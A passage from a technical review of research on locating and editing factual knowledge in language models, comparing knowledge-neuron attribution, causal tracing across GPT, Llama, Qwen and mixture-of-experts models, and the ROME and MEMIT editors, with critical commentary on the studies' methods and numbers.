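If the ratios for the two operations are similar, a score of 4 means that each is about 2, so the neurons would affect their own fact only about twice as much as an unrelated one. Because the unrelated fact is always of another type, the test also cannot distinguish neurons for Ireland's capital from neurons for capitals in general.

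The neurons were mostly in the final layers of m-BERT, but in the early, middle and final layers of m-GPT. This suggests that the top-layer result from BERT does not simply carry over to decoders, although some of the spread may come from dividing by layer totals.

### Neurons shared by several languages

If a model stores a fact independently of language, the same neurons should matter for "The capital of Ireland is" and for its Chinese translation. Chen and colleagues computed the knowledge neurons in each language and kept those found in both. These "language-independent" neurons were mostly in the last one or two layers. The table uses the same ratio score as before to compare the effects of changing three sets of neurons.

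| Facts and model | Shared neurons | Neurons from the other language | Neurons from both languages, one after the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, m-BERT | 2.359 | 2.139 | 3.800 |
| English, m-GPT | 2.542 | 2.400 | 4.285 |
| Chinese, m-BERT | 7.175 | 2.292 | 4.092 |
| Chinese, m-GPT | 8.868 | 2.350 | 3.654 |

Chen and colleagues stress the shared neurons' large advantage in Chinese. In English, the shared neurons barely beat the other language's neurons, and changing both sets in turn worked better. The paper calls the experiment cross-lingual editing, but it only silences and doubles neurons, so it does not show that one can write a new fact for both languages at once.

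*One Mind, Many Tongues* extended the work to Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with a method named MATRICE. Its dataset contains 7,849 facts in seven languages, with about three wordings per fact and language, generated with Claude 3 Opus. MATRICE scores each neuron as AMIG does, then rewards consistency across wordings by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from a multiple of the mean:

$$s = \alpha_1\,\mathrm{mean}(\mathrm{Attr}) - \alpha_2\,\mathrm{sd}(\mathrm{Attr})$$

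This replaces the rule that a neuron must pass the threshold in a certain percentage of prompts. A second step applies the same idea across languages, after rescaling. With $s_{ij}$ for the score of neuron $i$ in language $j$, the printed rescaling is

$$\bar s_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \min_k s_{ik}}{\max_k s_{ik} - \min_k s_{ik}}$$

This formula removes information about a neuron's importance. Scores of 0.10, 0.19 and 0.20 in three languages become 0, 0.9 and 1, and so do scores a hundred times smaller. A neuron with exactly the same score in every language, which is the ideal language-agnostic neuron, gives zero divided by zero. In the paper, the formula is meant to correct for languages with generally higher scores. That would require rescaling across neurons within each language, which the code may do.

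In both Llama models, the last few layers held the highest proportion of the selected neurons, with some in the lower and middle layers. Silencing the neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. In most cases, these changes were larger than with AMIG's neurons or random ones. Using only one wording per fact reduced the effect to 86.5% of its full size in Llama-2 and 84.5% in Llama-3, so using several wordings helps in gated models too.

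Doubling the neurons' activations also corrected some answers the models had got wrong in Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean. For one relation in Finnish, accuracy in Llama-3 rose from zero to 45%. The method requires the correct answer to find the neurons, so it is not a way to make a model more knowledgeable.

To edit a fact, the paper subtracts the old answer's embedding from the selected rows and adds the new answer's embedding, as in the KN edit. It uses English words for the answers but does not specify which embedding matrix it uses. The next table gives the average results, in per cent, for prompts in any of the seven languages.

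| Model and neurons | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MATRICE | 67.60 | 64.56 | 11.19 |
| Llama-2-7B, AMIG | 47.40 | 43.62 | 9.95 |
| Llama-2-7B, random | 43.44 | 37.04 | 7.35 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATRICE | 71.72 | 68.49 | 11.87 |
| Llama-3-8B, AMIG | 50.29 | 46.28 | 10.55 |
| Llama-3-8B, random | 46.08 | 39.30 | 7.80 |

Specificity here is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model's top prediction stays the same, so at 11% the edit has changed nearly nine in ten of those predictions. The paper attributes the low specificity to the relatively large number of neurons it has to edit. Editing random neurons achieves an efficacy of more than 40%, whereas in BERT random edits never produced the intended answer. On English prompts, random neurons have higher efficacy than AMIG's neurons (56.01 versus 49.80 in Llama-2). Writing an answer's embedding into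 enough rows may make that answer likely on almost any prompt, in which case high efficacy would be weak evidence of where the original fact was stored.

The published numbers also contain an unexplained coincidence. AMIG's efficacy in Llama-2 differs between this experiment and a separate one on erasing facts for each of the seven languages, yet the seven values add up to exactly 331.81 in both. The totals also match in m-BERT, at 251.02, and almost match in Llama-3. The comparisons with AMIG deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

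### Neurons that can stand in for each other

Chen and colleagues also looked for pairs of knowledge neurons in which either one is enough to express the fact. They silenced each neuron alone and kept those whose silencing reduced the answer's probability by no more than a small threshold $T_{\text{low}}$. They then silenced these neurons in pairs and kept every pair for which the probability fell by more than $T_{\text{high}}$. They call such neurons "degenerate", a term from biology for different structures that can perform the same function. Each neuron may also contribute to other facts, unlike a plain duplicate.

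The definition identifies redundancy only if $T_{\text{high}}$ is more than twice $T_{\text{low}}$. Otherwise, two independent neurons can qualify. For example, if suppressing either neuron reduces the probability by 0.04 and suppressing both reduces it by 0.08, they qualify when $T_{\text{low}}$ is 0.05 and $T_{\text{high}}$ is 0.07, although neither compensates for the other.

The search also begins with neurons that attribution has already selected, so it misses pairs in which both neurons scored too low to be selected. The pairs that Chen and colleagues found in BERT, GPT-2 and the multilingual models are therefore evidence that such redundancy exists, but they don't establish how common it is. Larger groups could exist too, but the researchers tested only pairs to keep the computation manageable.

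They used the average activation of these neurons to classify statements as true or false. In m-GPT on Chinese facts, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 167,150% compared with asking the model directly. The percentage is so large because asking directly scored only 0.0004. In the English version of BERT, F1 rose from 0.460 to 0.535.

### Scoring neurons by their direct effect

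Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid gradients altogether. They ask how much a neuron would change the prediction if the model read its answer from the residual stream at that layer. Let $x$ be the stream at the prediction position just before the MLP adds its output, and let $n_iv_i$ be the neuron's contribution. The importance of neuron $i$ for the answer $w$ is

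$$\mathrm{Imp}(i) = \log p(w \mid x + n_i v_i) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

where $p(w \mid x)$ comes from multiplying $x$ by the output embeddings and applying softmax. One ordinary run of the model supplies all the activations, and no later layer has to run again. The score uses the correct embedding matrix by design, and it works for a gated neuron of either sign because it takes the whole contribution $n_iv_i$.

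The experiments used TriviaQA questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. The researchers kept cases where the model ranked the correct token among its top ten, which left 3,141 for Llama-7B and 1,350 for GPT2-large. For each question, they set the parameters of the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons to zero.

| How they ranked the neurons | Probability of the answer in Llama-7B afterwards |
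|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability | 9.2% |
| Increase in probability | 10.0% |
| Log-probability from the neuron alone | 10.8% |
| Size of the activation | 22.9% |

Removing ten of the 352,256 neurons thus cuts the answer's probability by more than half. GPT2-large gave a similar result, with the probability falling from 7.1% to 3.4%. Ranking neurons by activation fails in Llama, as it did in BERT. Yu and Ananiadou compared only methods that need no gradients or repeated runs, and they leave a comparison with causal and gradient-based methods to future work. The results therefore do not show that their score finds better neurons than knowledge attribution does.

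Ranking neurons by log-probability instead of probability changes which layers look important. In Llama-7B, ranking by the increase in probability selected neurons in layers 23 to 31, while ranking by the increase in log-probability selected neurons in layers 17 to 31. The researchers explained the difference by moving step by step from the prompt's initial vector to its final one. The log-probability of the answer rose steadily over the first two-thirds of the way, but the probability rose mainly in the last third. Early contributions can make an answer much more likely than before while its probability is still tiny. A score based on probability therefore favours the upper layers, which explains part of their prominence in such rankings.

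The score covers only direct effects because it ignores later layers. Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons it finds "value neurons" and add a second score for "query neurons", which help activate them. This second score is the inner product of a query neuron's output with the value neuron's incoming weights. The paper uses the formula for a classic MLP, but in a gated neuron the effects of the two incoming vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, depend on each other. For example, raising the gate makes the neuron's activation more negative if the second factor is negative. A version for Llama's MLP neurons should use the gradient of the product of the gate and the second factor with respect to the input, which combines both vectors.

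The researchers mainly identified query neurons for the value neurons in attention, which avoid this difficulty because they have only one vector of incoming weights. In Llama-7B, silencing 1,000 query neurons in the lower MLP layers, chosen separately for each question, reduced the answer's probability by 95%, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. The middle and upper attention layers did most to activate the value neurons in the upper MLPs, and the lower MLPs did most to activate the neurons in those attention layers. This chain fits the idea that knowledge neurons and causal tracing detect different stages of recall.

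It is less clear how specific the neurons are. For questions about months, 95 value neurons ranked in the top 300 in more than half of the cases, compared with 13 for questions about languages. Neurons that recur like this probably support a kind of answer rather than a single fact.

Silencing tests also favour methods that rank neurons by their effect on the answer. A test would avoid this bias if it trained new facts into a chosen set of neurons, with all other weights frozen, and checked whether each method finds that set. *One Mind, Many Tongues* trained Llama models in this way for another purpose. After training only the weights of its selected neurons on new English facts, Llama-2 answered 97.43% of the new questions and 92.18% of those it had known before. With an equal number of random neurons, the figures were 62.15% and 70.48%. In both models, the changes responsible for the new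 answers must lie in the trained weights, so a localisation method's results can be checked against them.

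## Does causal tracing find the same pattern in Llama, Qwen and other models?

Causal tracing needs less adapting than the knowledge-neuron method, because Meng and colleagues developed it on GPT-2, which is a decoder like Llama and Qwen. The three runs and the prediction position stay the same. In most newer decoders, early MLPs again have strong effects at the last subject token. In Qwen models, attention in the first layers also has strong effects, but the tests give conflicting evidence about what that means.

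### Settings to change for a new model

The amount of noise has to be chosen to suit each model's embeddings, because noise that hides the subject in one model may barely affect another. Meng and colleagues changed the standard deviation to 0.025 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX (20 billion), both open models.

Tokenizers differ too. Llama's puts a beginning-of-text token before the prompt, while GPT-2's and Qwen-2.5's do not by default. A program that ignores this extra token will corrupt the wrong positions. Without the token, a subject that opens the prompt occupies the first position, which often receives a lot of attention whatever the word is, so noise there may do more than hide the subject. GPT-2 XL's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, Llama-3's has 128,256 and Qwen-2.5's has about 152,000, so a name that GPT-2 splits into three tokens may be a single token in Qwen.

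The order of attention and MLP affects how to read the results. In GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added its output. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the two work in parallel:

$$\text{sequential: } m^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}\big(h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)}\big) \qquad \text{parallel: } m^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}\big(h^{(l-1)}\big)$$

In a sequential model, restoring an attention output also changes the input of the MLP in the same layer, so part of the measured attention effect may pass through that MLP. In a parallel model, the restored output reaches MLPs only in later layers. Gated MLPs require no change to the tracing method, because tracing restores the MLP's output after the last matrix.

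When a prompt has more than one informative part, researchers must also choose which parts to corrupt. *PRISM Edit* (2026) used 500 facts that change over time and corrupted the subject and the time expression separately in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to get a map for each part.

Finally, a window of ten layers covers much more of a shallow network than of GPT-2 XL.

| Model | Layers | Share covered by ten layers | Window with the same share as in GPT-2 XL |
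|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 21% | 10 layers |
| GPT-NeoX | 44 | 23% | 9 layers |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 31% | 7 layers |
| GPT-J, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 36% | 6 layers |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 63% | 3 layers |

The window also distorts the results for the lowest layers. It runs from four layers below its centre to five above, so a window centred on layer 0 contains only six layers. The window centred on layer 4 is the first complete window and the last to include layer 0. If layer 0 had a large effect and its neighbours each added a little, the curve would peak at layer 4.

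### GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

Meng and colleagues traced both models with the GPT-2 XL prompts, leaving out any where the larger model would have predicted a different word. The main pattern held, with MLPs having a large effect at the last subject token and attention dominating at the prediction position. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large also showed the MLP effect, though its peak layer varied between models.

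Attention in the first layers had a stronger effect at the last subject token in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention weights might store more of the facts in those two models, or that a model with fewer layers might have to gather the pieces of a name within a layer or two.

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, the paper that introduced MEMIT, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the freezing test on GPT-J with 501 facts. Freezing attention at the last subject token barely changed the effects of restored states, whereas freezing the MLPs there greatly reduced them, up to about layer 8. They concluded that attention at this token is not an important mediator of recall, and that its early effect probably reflects the model recognising the name as a unit.

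The conclusion is plausible, but the test could hardly have detected a contribution from the first attention layers. A state restored after layer 3 already includes the clean attention outputs of the layers below, and freezing later modules does not remove them. If the researcher restores an earlier state at "Needle", the word "Space" is still corrupted, so attention would bring in corrupted information from it with or without freezing. The test therefore shows that GPT-J needs little further attention at this token once it has assembled the name, but not whether the early attention layers supply only the name or also some of the facts.

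### Seventeen models from four families

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, covering five GPT models, three Llama models, five Qwen-2.5 models and four that they group as DeepSeek. Those last four are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its R1 reasoning model, so they do not test an independent architecture.

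For each model, the researchers sampled 100 CounterFact sentences that it completed correctly. They added noise with three times the standard deviation of the subject embeddings, then restored attention or MLP outputs. In a separate knockout experiment without noise, they set one module's outputs at the last subject token to zero over five consecutive layers.

| Models | Restoring outputs: where the effects were strong | Knockout: where the damage was large |
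|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (four sizes) and GPT-J | Early MLPs, and also early attention in GPT-2 Large | Early MLPs in most models |
| Llama-3 (1B, 3B, 8B) | Early MLPs | Early MLPs in 1B and 8B, early attention in 3B |
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5B to 14B) | Early attention and early MLPs | Early attention in most models |
| R1-distilled Qwen (1.5B, 7B, 14B) | Early attention and early MLPs | Early attention in 1.5B, both in 14B, inconsistent in 7B |
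| R1-distilled Llama (8B) | No clear attention effect | Early MLPs |

Choe and colleagues conclude from these results that in Qwen-based models, the earliest attention modules contribute more to recall than MLPs do. The restoration results across model sizes support a weaker claim, that both contribute.

A third experiment, similar to the freezing test in GPT-J, suggests the opposite. Choe and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to quantify how concentrated the effects were in a few layers. They then replaced the outputs of the most important layers with corrupted ones and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

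| Model | Loss after severing MLPs | Loss after severing attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B | 84% | −0.1% |

By this measure, MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models, and attention matters least in the two Qwen models. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to a weakness of the severing test, in which information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They treat the knockout results as more reliable.

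The results may not conflict. Restoring early attention outputs puts back information that the noise removed, including some from other parts of the name. Severing attention after restoring a whole state leaves most of that information in place, for the same reason as in GPT-J. Both results would follow if attention first prepared a representation of the subject and the MLPs then used it to retrieve facts.

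The choice of layer could add to the discrepancy. In both Qwen models, the attention effect was most concentrated in the fourth layer. Choe and colleagues describe restoring a module at a specific layer, but they adapted Meng and colleagues' code, which restores a window of ten layers. If they kept that window, a peak at layer 4 could come from attention in layer 0, and severing layer 4 would miss its source.

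The knockout experiment also has limits. Choe and colleagues took the model's 50 most probable tokens and counted how many resembled words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. They measured similarity with a separate language model and counted a token if it scored at least 0.7 against one of those words. By this standard, "combat" matches "fight" (0.71), but "movie" does not match "cinema" (0.68). The score measures whether the model still produces words related to the subject, so for the Space Needle, "tower" could count as much as "Seattle".

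The knockout results are good evidence that Qwen needs its early attention layers, but weak evidence that they store facts. Early attention may only combine "Space" and "Needle" into a representation of one building. Setting its output to zero would still lower the score sharply, because later layers would no longer receive the right subject. Choe and colleagues nevertheless recommend that editors target attention more than MLPs in Qwen. They base this on tracing and knockouts, not on trial edits.

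### Architecture, training or settings?

If early attention mattered only for joining a subject's tokens, its effect should disappear when the subject is a single token. Choe and colleagues tested this on 100 sentences with single-token subjects, reworded so that all the models made the same predictions. The effect persisted in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its R1-distilled version, while GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B still relied mainly on early MLPs. In every model, the word after the subject also became more important.

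This is evidence against the simplest version of the name-assembly explanation, but it does not establish that attention retrieves the fact. A token can attend to itself, in which case the attention output contains a transformed copy of the token's own embedding. Restoring that output in the corrupted run could restore information about which subject the prompt names, and the MLPs could use it to retrieve the fact.

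Choe and colleagues also compared the models' designs and found no single feature that separates the two groups.

| Possible cause | Evidence against it as the only cause |
|---|---|
| Few layers | GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and shows no clear attention effect, while Qwen-2.5-14B has 48 and does |
| Width of the MLP | Llama-3.1-8B (14,336 neurons per layer) and Qwen-2.5-14B (13,824) are similar but differ in pattern |
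| Number of attention heads | Both the smallest total (336) and the largest (1,920) belong to Qwen models |
| Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values | Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 both use it |
| Large vocabulary | Llama-3's is close to Qwen's in size, but Llama-3.2-1B behaves like GPT-2 XL |

These comparisons show that none of these features is a sufficient explanation on its own, though a combination of them could be. Choe and colleagues suggest that design choices interact with training, but they don't settle on a cause.

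DeepSeek fine-tuned both Qwen and Llama on R1's output, and each distilled model largely kept the pattern of its base model. This kind of fine-tuning probably isn't the cause of the difference, which leaves the base models' architecture and original training. Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 share their main components, including gated MLPs and sequential attention, so differences in training are at least as plausible a cause as architecture. Separating their effects would require training the same architecture on different data, or different architectures on the same data.

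The method's settings could also contribute. The missing beginning-of-text token cannot explain the pattern on its own, because GPT-2's tokenizer does not add one either. Noise is harder to rule out because it enters at the embeddings, just before the attention layers in question. Zhang and Nanda also found that swapping the subject for another instead of adding noise can greatly weaken a peak. Tracing Llama and Qwen with the same pairs of swapped subjects would show whether the difference depends on noise.

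### Traces of models from 2025

Apart from the R1-distilled models, the newest decoder traced in these studies is Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects 8 of them for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, compared it with the older Mixtral-8x7B, which selects 2 of 8.

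They added noise to the subject and restored the combined output of a layer's experts at the prediction position. They scored each restoration by the logit difference between the correct object and a false one. For each model, they used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested the choice on another 128.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen layer | 44 of 0–47 | 19 of 0–31 |
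| Gain from restoring all its experts | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Gain from restoring the chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Chosen expert's advantage over other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounts for about half of the layer's effect. Inserting that expert's contribution from a different fact gave a gain of −0.032, so the effect depends on the fact in the prompt. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one, but the pair that the router selected did better than other pairs. Lu and colleagues do not attribute this contrast to the number of experts, because the two models differ in too many other ways.

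These results cannot confirm or contradict the early site in GPT-2 XL, because Lu and colleagues restored nothing at the last subject token and did not test attention. The late layer in Qwen3 is closer to the site used in knowledge attribution, the MLPs at the prediction position. Even there, restoring the expert had only a partial effect and never made the correct object the model's top prediction.

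The original pattern does appear in some newer models that are not decoders. Park and Jo found both the early MLP site and the late attention site in all four masked diffusion models they traced.

### Which layers do editors change in Llama?

Editing programs come with a preset layer for each model, and studies often adopt it without a new trace. With layers numbered from 0, the published choices are:

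| Model and source | ROME | MEMIT | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, original papers | 17 | 13–17 | Tracing |
| GPT-J, original papers | 5 | 3–8 | Tracing |
| Llama-2-7B, *EasyEdit* | 5 | 4–8 | Tracing |
| Llama-2-7B, trial edits | – | 1 | Best score over all layers |
| Llama-3-8B, trial edits | 1 | 1 | Best score over all layers |

*EasyEdit* reports that its traces of Llama-2-7B show an early site at layer 5 and that the effect of freezing the MLPs shrinks after layer 8. Later papers have adopted these values by convention. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) took its Llama-2 layers from earlier papers, and *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) used layer 5 with a different implementation of ROME. *EasyEdit*'s published list of defaults uses Llama-2-7B as its example and gives no layer for Llama-3.

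In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) used trial edits instead of causal tracing to choose a layer, because earlier work had found that traced layers were not always the best ones to edit. They made 1,000 separate CounterFact edits at each layer of Llama-3-8B and combined efficacy, generalisation and specificity into one score. Layer 1 scored highest for both ROME and MEMIT. In a similar search with MEMIT in Llama-2-7B, layer 1 also scored higher than the usual layer 5.

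Yoon and colleagues report scores of 94.10 for MEMIT and 94.15 for ROME at layer 1 of Llama-3, but the exact scores need checking. Another table lists the same two rows of results as two settings of MEMIT alone, so at least one table is probably mislabelled. The choice of layer 1 comes from the separate search over all layers.

Friedman and Song (2026) combined tracing with test edits in *Circuit-Diff*. They traced Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and chose layers 3 to 10 for MEMIT because freezing MLPs there had the largest effect relative to freezing attention. They also compared eight candidate ranges by making the same 1,000 edits in each. This check is worthwhile because earlier studies found that the choice of editing layer predicts editing success better than tracing scores do, as *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes.

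## Which method leads to better edits?

Edits should work better when a method locates facts more accurately, but each method came with its own editor, so comparing KN edits with ROME edits also compares two ways of changing weights. The KN edit adds a fixed combination of word embeddings to the output rows of a few neurons, whereas ROME and MEMIT calculate what to write for each new fact.

### How ROME writes one fact

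To insert the new fact (Space Needle, located in, Paris), ROME changes only $W_{\text{out}}$, the last matrix of one MLP (layer 17 in GPT-2 XL). Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as an associative memory and add one pair to it, a key for the subject and a value for its new property.

The key $k_*$ is the vector of neuron activations at the last subject token, which has 6,400 entries in GPT-2 XL. These activations depend partly on the words before the subject, so ROME averages them over 20 short random texts, each followed by "Space Needle". Without these texts, ROME's overall score on CounterFact falls from 89.2 to 86.1.

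The value $v_*$ is an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris". To find it, ROME substitutes a trial vector $z$ for the MLP's output at the last subject token and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, to minimise

$$-\log P_z(\text{Paris} \mid \text{prompt}) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $p'$ is the prompt "Space Needle is a". The second term measures how much the trial vector changes the model's idea of what kind of thing the Space Needle is. Meng and colleagues call such a change "essence drift". One of the fine-tuning methods they tested moved Liberty Island to Scotland and also turned it into a university campus.

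So far no weights have changed. The last step looks for the matrix that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ exactly and otherwise fits the existing pairs as well as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, and its solution is

$$\hat W_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + \frac{C^{-1}k_*^{\top}\,(v_* - k_*W_{\text{out}})}{k_*C^{-1}k_*^{\top}}, \qquad C = K^{\top}K$$

Multiplying $\hat W_{\text{out}}$ on the left by $k_*$ confirms that $k_*\hat W_{\text{out}} = v_*$. Nobody can list the keys $K$ that a model acquired in training, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from the activations at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. An edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds.

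For any other key $k'$, the MLP's output changes by

$$\frac{k'C^{-1}k_*^{\top}}{k_*C^{-1}k_*^{\top}}\,(v_* - k_*W_{\text{out}})$$

Every text therefore receives the same change at a different strength. For example, a layer might have two neurons whose average squared activations on ordinary text are 4 and 0.25, and whose average product is zero. The Space Needle activates them at 2 and 1. ROME adds 0.1 of the required change to the first neuron's row and 0.8 to the second's, so the Space Needle receives the full change ($2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.8 = 1$). Another subject with activations of 2 and 0 receives 0.2 of the change. Without $C$, the rows would get 0.4 and 0.2, and the other subject would receive 0.8 of the change. The matrix $C$ directs the edit towards neurons that are unusually active for the Space Needle.

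It does not separate one fact about the Space Needle from another. The activations at "Needle" do not depend on the words that follow, so prompts about its city and its height both receive nearly the full change. Only the second term of the loss limits this somewhat, and it is computed on a single prompt.

Within one layer, the KN and ROME edits are each a column of numbers multiplied by one vector. KN's column has a 1 for each chosen neuron and a 0 for every other, and its vector is $8e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}$. ROME uses $C^{-1}k_*^{\top}$ as the column, which generally changes every row, and trains the vector.

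### How MEMIT writes many

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and later edits interfere with earlier ones. In GPT-J, it works well for up to ten edits but deteriorates at 32 or more. Meng and colleagues developed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts at once. It spreads each change over several layers.

It first finds a target vector $z_i$ for each fact $i$. This vector replaces the whole residual stream at the last subject token after the last layer to be edited, $L$, and not just one MLP's output. MEMIT then goes through the layers in ascending order. At layer $l$, it aims to add

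$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{z_i - h_i^{(L)}}{L - l + 1}$$

and recalculates $h_i^{(L)}$ before moving on. For layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, layer 3 aims for a sixth of the change, layer 4 for a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 for all that remains. If every step succeeds, each layer contributes a sixth.

Within a layer, MEMIT puts the keys of the new facts into the rows of $K_1$ and the changes it wants into the rows of $R$, and adds this to the matrix:

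$$\Delta = (C_0 + K_1^{\top}K_1)^{-1}K_1^{\top}R$$

$C_0$ is the average of $k^{\top}k$ over Wikipedia text multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old associations count against the new ones. For a single fact, the formula reduces to

$$\Delta = \frac{C_0^{-1}k_*^{\top}\,r}{1 + q}, \qquad q = k_*C_0^{-1}k_*^{\top}$$

MEMIT uses the same column as ROME but moves the output by only $q/(1+q)$ of the requested change, while ROME makes the full change. Meng and colleagues suggest that this is why ROME generalises better than MEMIT when there are few edits, though its specificity is slightly lower.

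After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on generalisation and 73.7% on specificity. ROME scored between 50.2% and 50.4% on all three, about the same as guessing between the old and new answers.

### Whole packages: KN edits against ROME

In the 2022 comparison, Meng and colleagues made 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL with each editor. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the next three columns. Fluency measures the variety of word pairs and triples in generated text, so it drops when the text becomes repetitive.

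| | Overall score | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-2 XL | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 626.6 |
| KN edit | 35.6 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 570.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning of one layer | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 621.4 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 621.9 |

The KN edit raised efficacy by 6.5 points and lowered specificity by 5.2, while ROME raised efficacy by 77.8 points and lowered specificity by 2.7. The loss of fluency also indicates that the KN edits changed the model's behaviour, but mostly in the wrong way. KN edits had worked somewhat better in BERT, where they were judged by a stricter standard.

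The KN edit had some disadvantages in this test. Meng and colleagues ran it with the default settings of *knowledge-neurons*, but they chose ROME's layer by tracing the same model and searched for the best settings for fine-tuning.

It does no better in newer models. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both editors on KnowEdit, the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues. In their test, an edit counts as successful only if the new answer becomes the model's top prediction. The table gives efficacy as a percentage for false facts from Wikidata and true facts from zsRE.

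| Model and facts | Unedited | KN edit | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, false facts | 21.5 | 18.1 | 99.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, false facts | 27.0 | 21.3 | 98.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, false facts | 23.1 | 17.1 | 99.4 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 28.1 | 23.6 | 99.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, zsRE | 40.6 | 24.0 | 97.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 31.8 | 28.6 | 98.7 |

After a KN edit, the models gave the desired answer less often than before in all six cases, and the drop was larger than the margins of error in three. In Llama-2, the KN edits on zsRE also changed about four in ten answers to other questions about the subject. Making the edits with the wrong embedding matrix could explain some of this in Llama, but not the weak result in GPT-2 XL, which has only one embedding matrix.

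The exact scores for ROME and MEMIT are less certain. Pan and colleagues ran the editors in EasyEdit. In November 2024, ZJUNLP announced on the benchmark's project page, *KnowEdit* (2024), that it had fixed bugs affecting both methods in EasyEdit and obtained better results. If Pan and colleagues used an earlier version, their table may understate how well ROME and MEMIT perform.

High efficacy on such prompts does not carry over to every kind of knowledge. He et al. tested edits about whole events in two Llama models and an R1-distilled one. Most editors that change weights performed poorly even on single edits and failed almost completely when edits accumulated.

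ROME is clearly a better editor than the knowledge neurons method, but this is only weak evidence about the locating methods. The two editing methods differ in the layer, the token position, the number of rows and the vector they write. ROME could still edit better from a poor location if its trained vector made up for it.

### One editor at two sites

A fairer test keeps the editor the same and changes only the location. Chun and Hur ran such a test on GPT-2 XL in *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They computed the integrated-gradients score of Dai and colleagues for the neurons in each MLP, averaged it over 500 prompts, and compared the resulting map of layers and tokens with a causal trace. The attribution scores were highest in the lowest layers, so they ran ROME at layer 1 and MEMIT at layers 1 to 5. For causal tracing, they used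 the usual layers, 17 for ROME and 13 to 17 for MEMIT. The results on zsRE were as follows.

| Editor and layers | Efficacy | Specificity | Portability | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, attribution (1) | 65.58 | 56.91 | 27.23 | 493.46 |
| ROME, tracing (17) | 99.88 | 67.83 | 35.04 | 577.19 |
| MEMIT, attribution (1–5) | 48.31 | 87.98 | 31.65 | 596.52 |
| MEMIT, tracing (13–17) | 64.35 | 81.89 | 32.12 | 593.56 |

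With ROME, editing the layer chosen by causal tracing gives better results on every measure. With MEMIT, tracing gives higher efficacy, but the layers chosen by attribution give higher specificity and very slightly higher fluency. Chun and Hur conclude that integrated gradients better preserve unrelated knowledge, which is true only of their MEMIT results. Even that advantage may come from failed edits, because an edit that barely changes the model is less likely to damage unrelated knowledge.

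The experiment isolates the choice of layer, but it does not test knowledge neurons. An average over a whole MLP can identify a different location from the few neurons that the original method selects at the prediction position. The average may favour the lowest layers of GPT-2 simply because the first MLP affects almost any prediction.

ROME also writes at the last subject token, which Meng and colleagues chose because of their traces. Their trials support that choice, since ROME edits at earlier or later tokens had poor generalisation, poor specificity or both. They also fine-tuned the attention weights in layer 33, near the second site that tracing identifies. The model then gave the new answer to the edited prompt but not to rewordings. Because ROME does not fine-tune, this comparison again changes the editing method as well as the location.

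Chun and Hur's paper is only two pages long, covers one old model, and reports no margins of error. The ranking of low and middle layers may not hold in other models. When Yoon and colleagues tried every layer of Llama-3-8B, ROME worked best at layer 1.

### Neurons with a trained update

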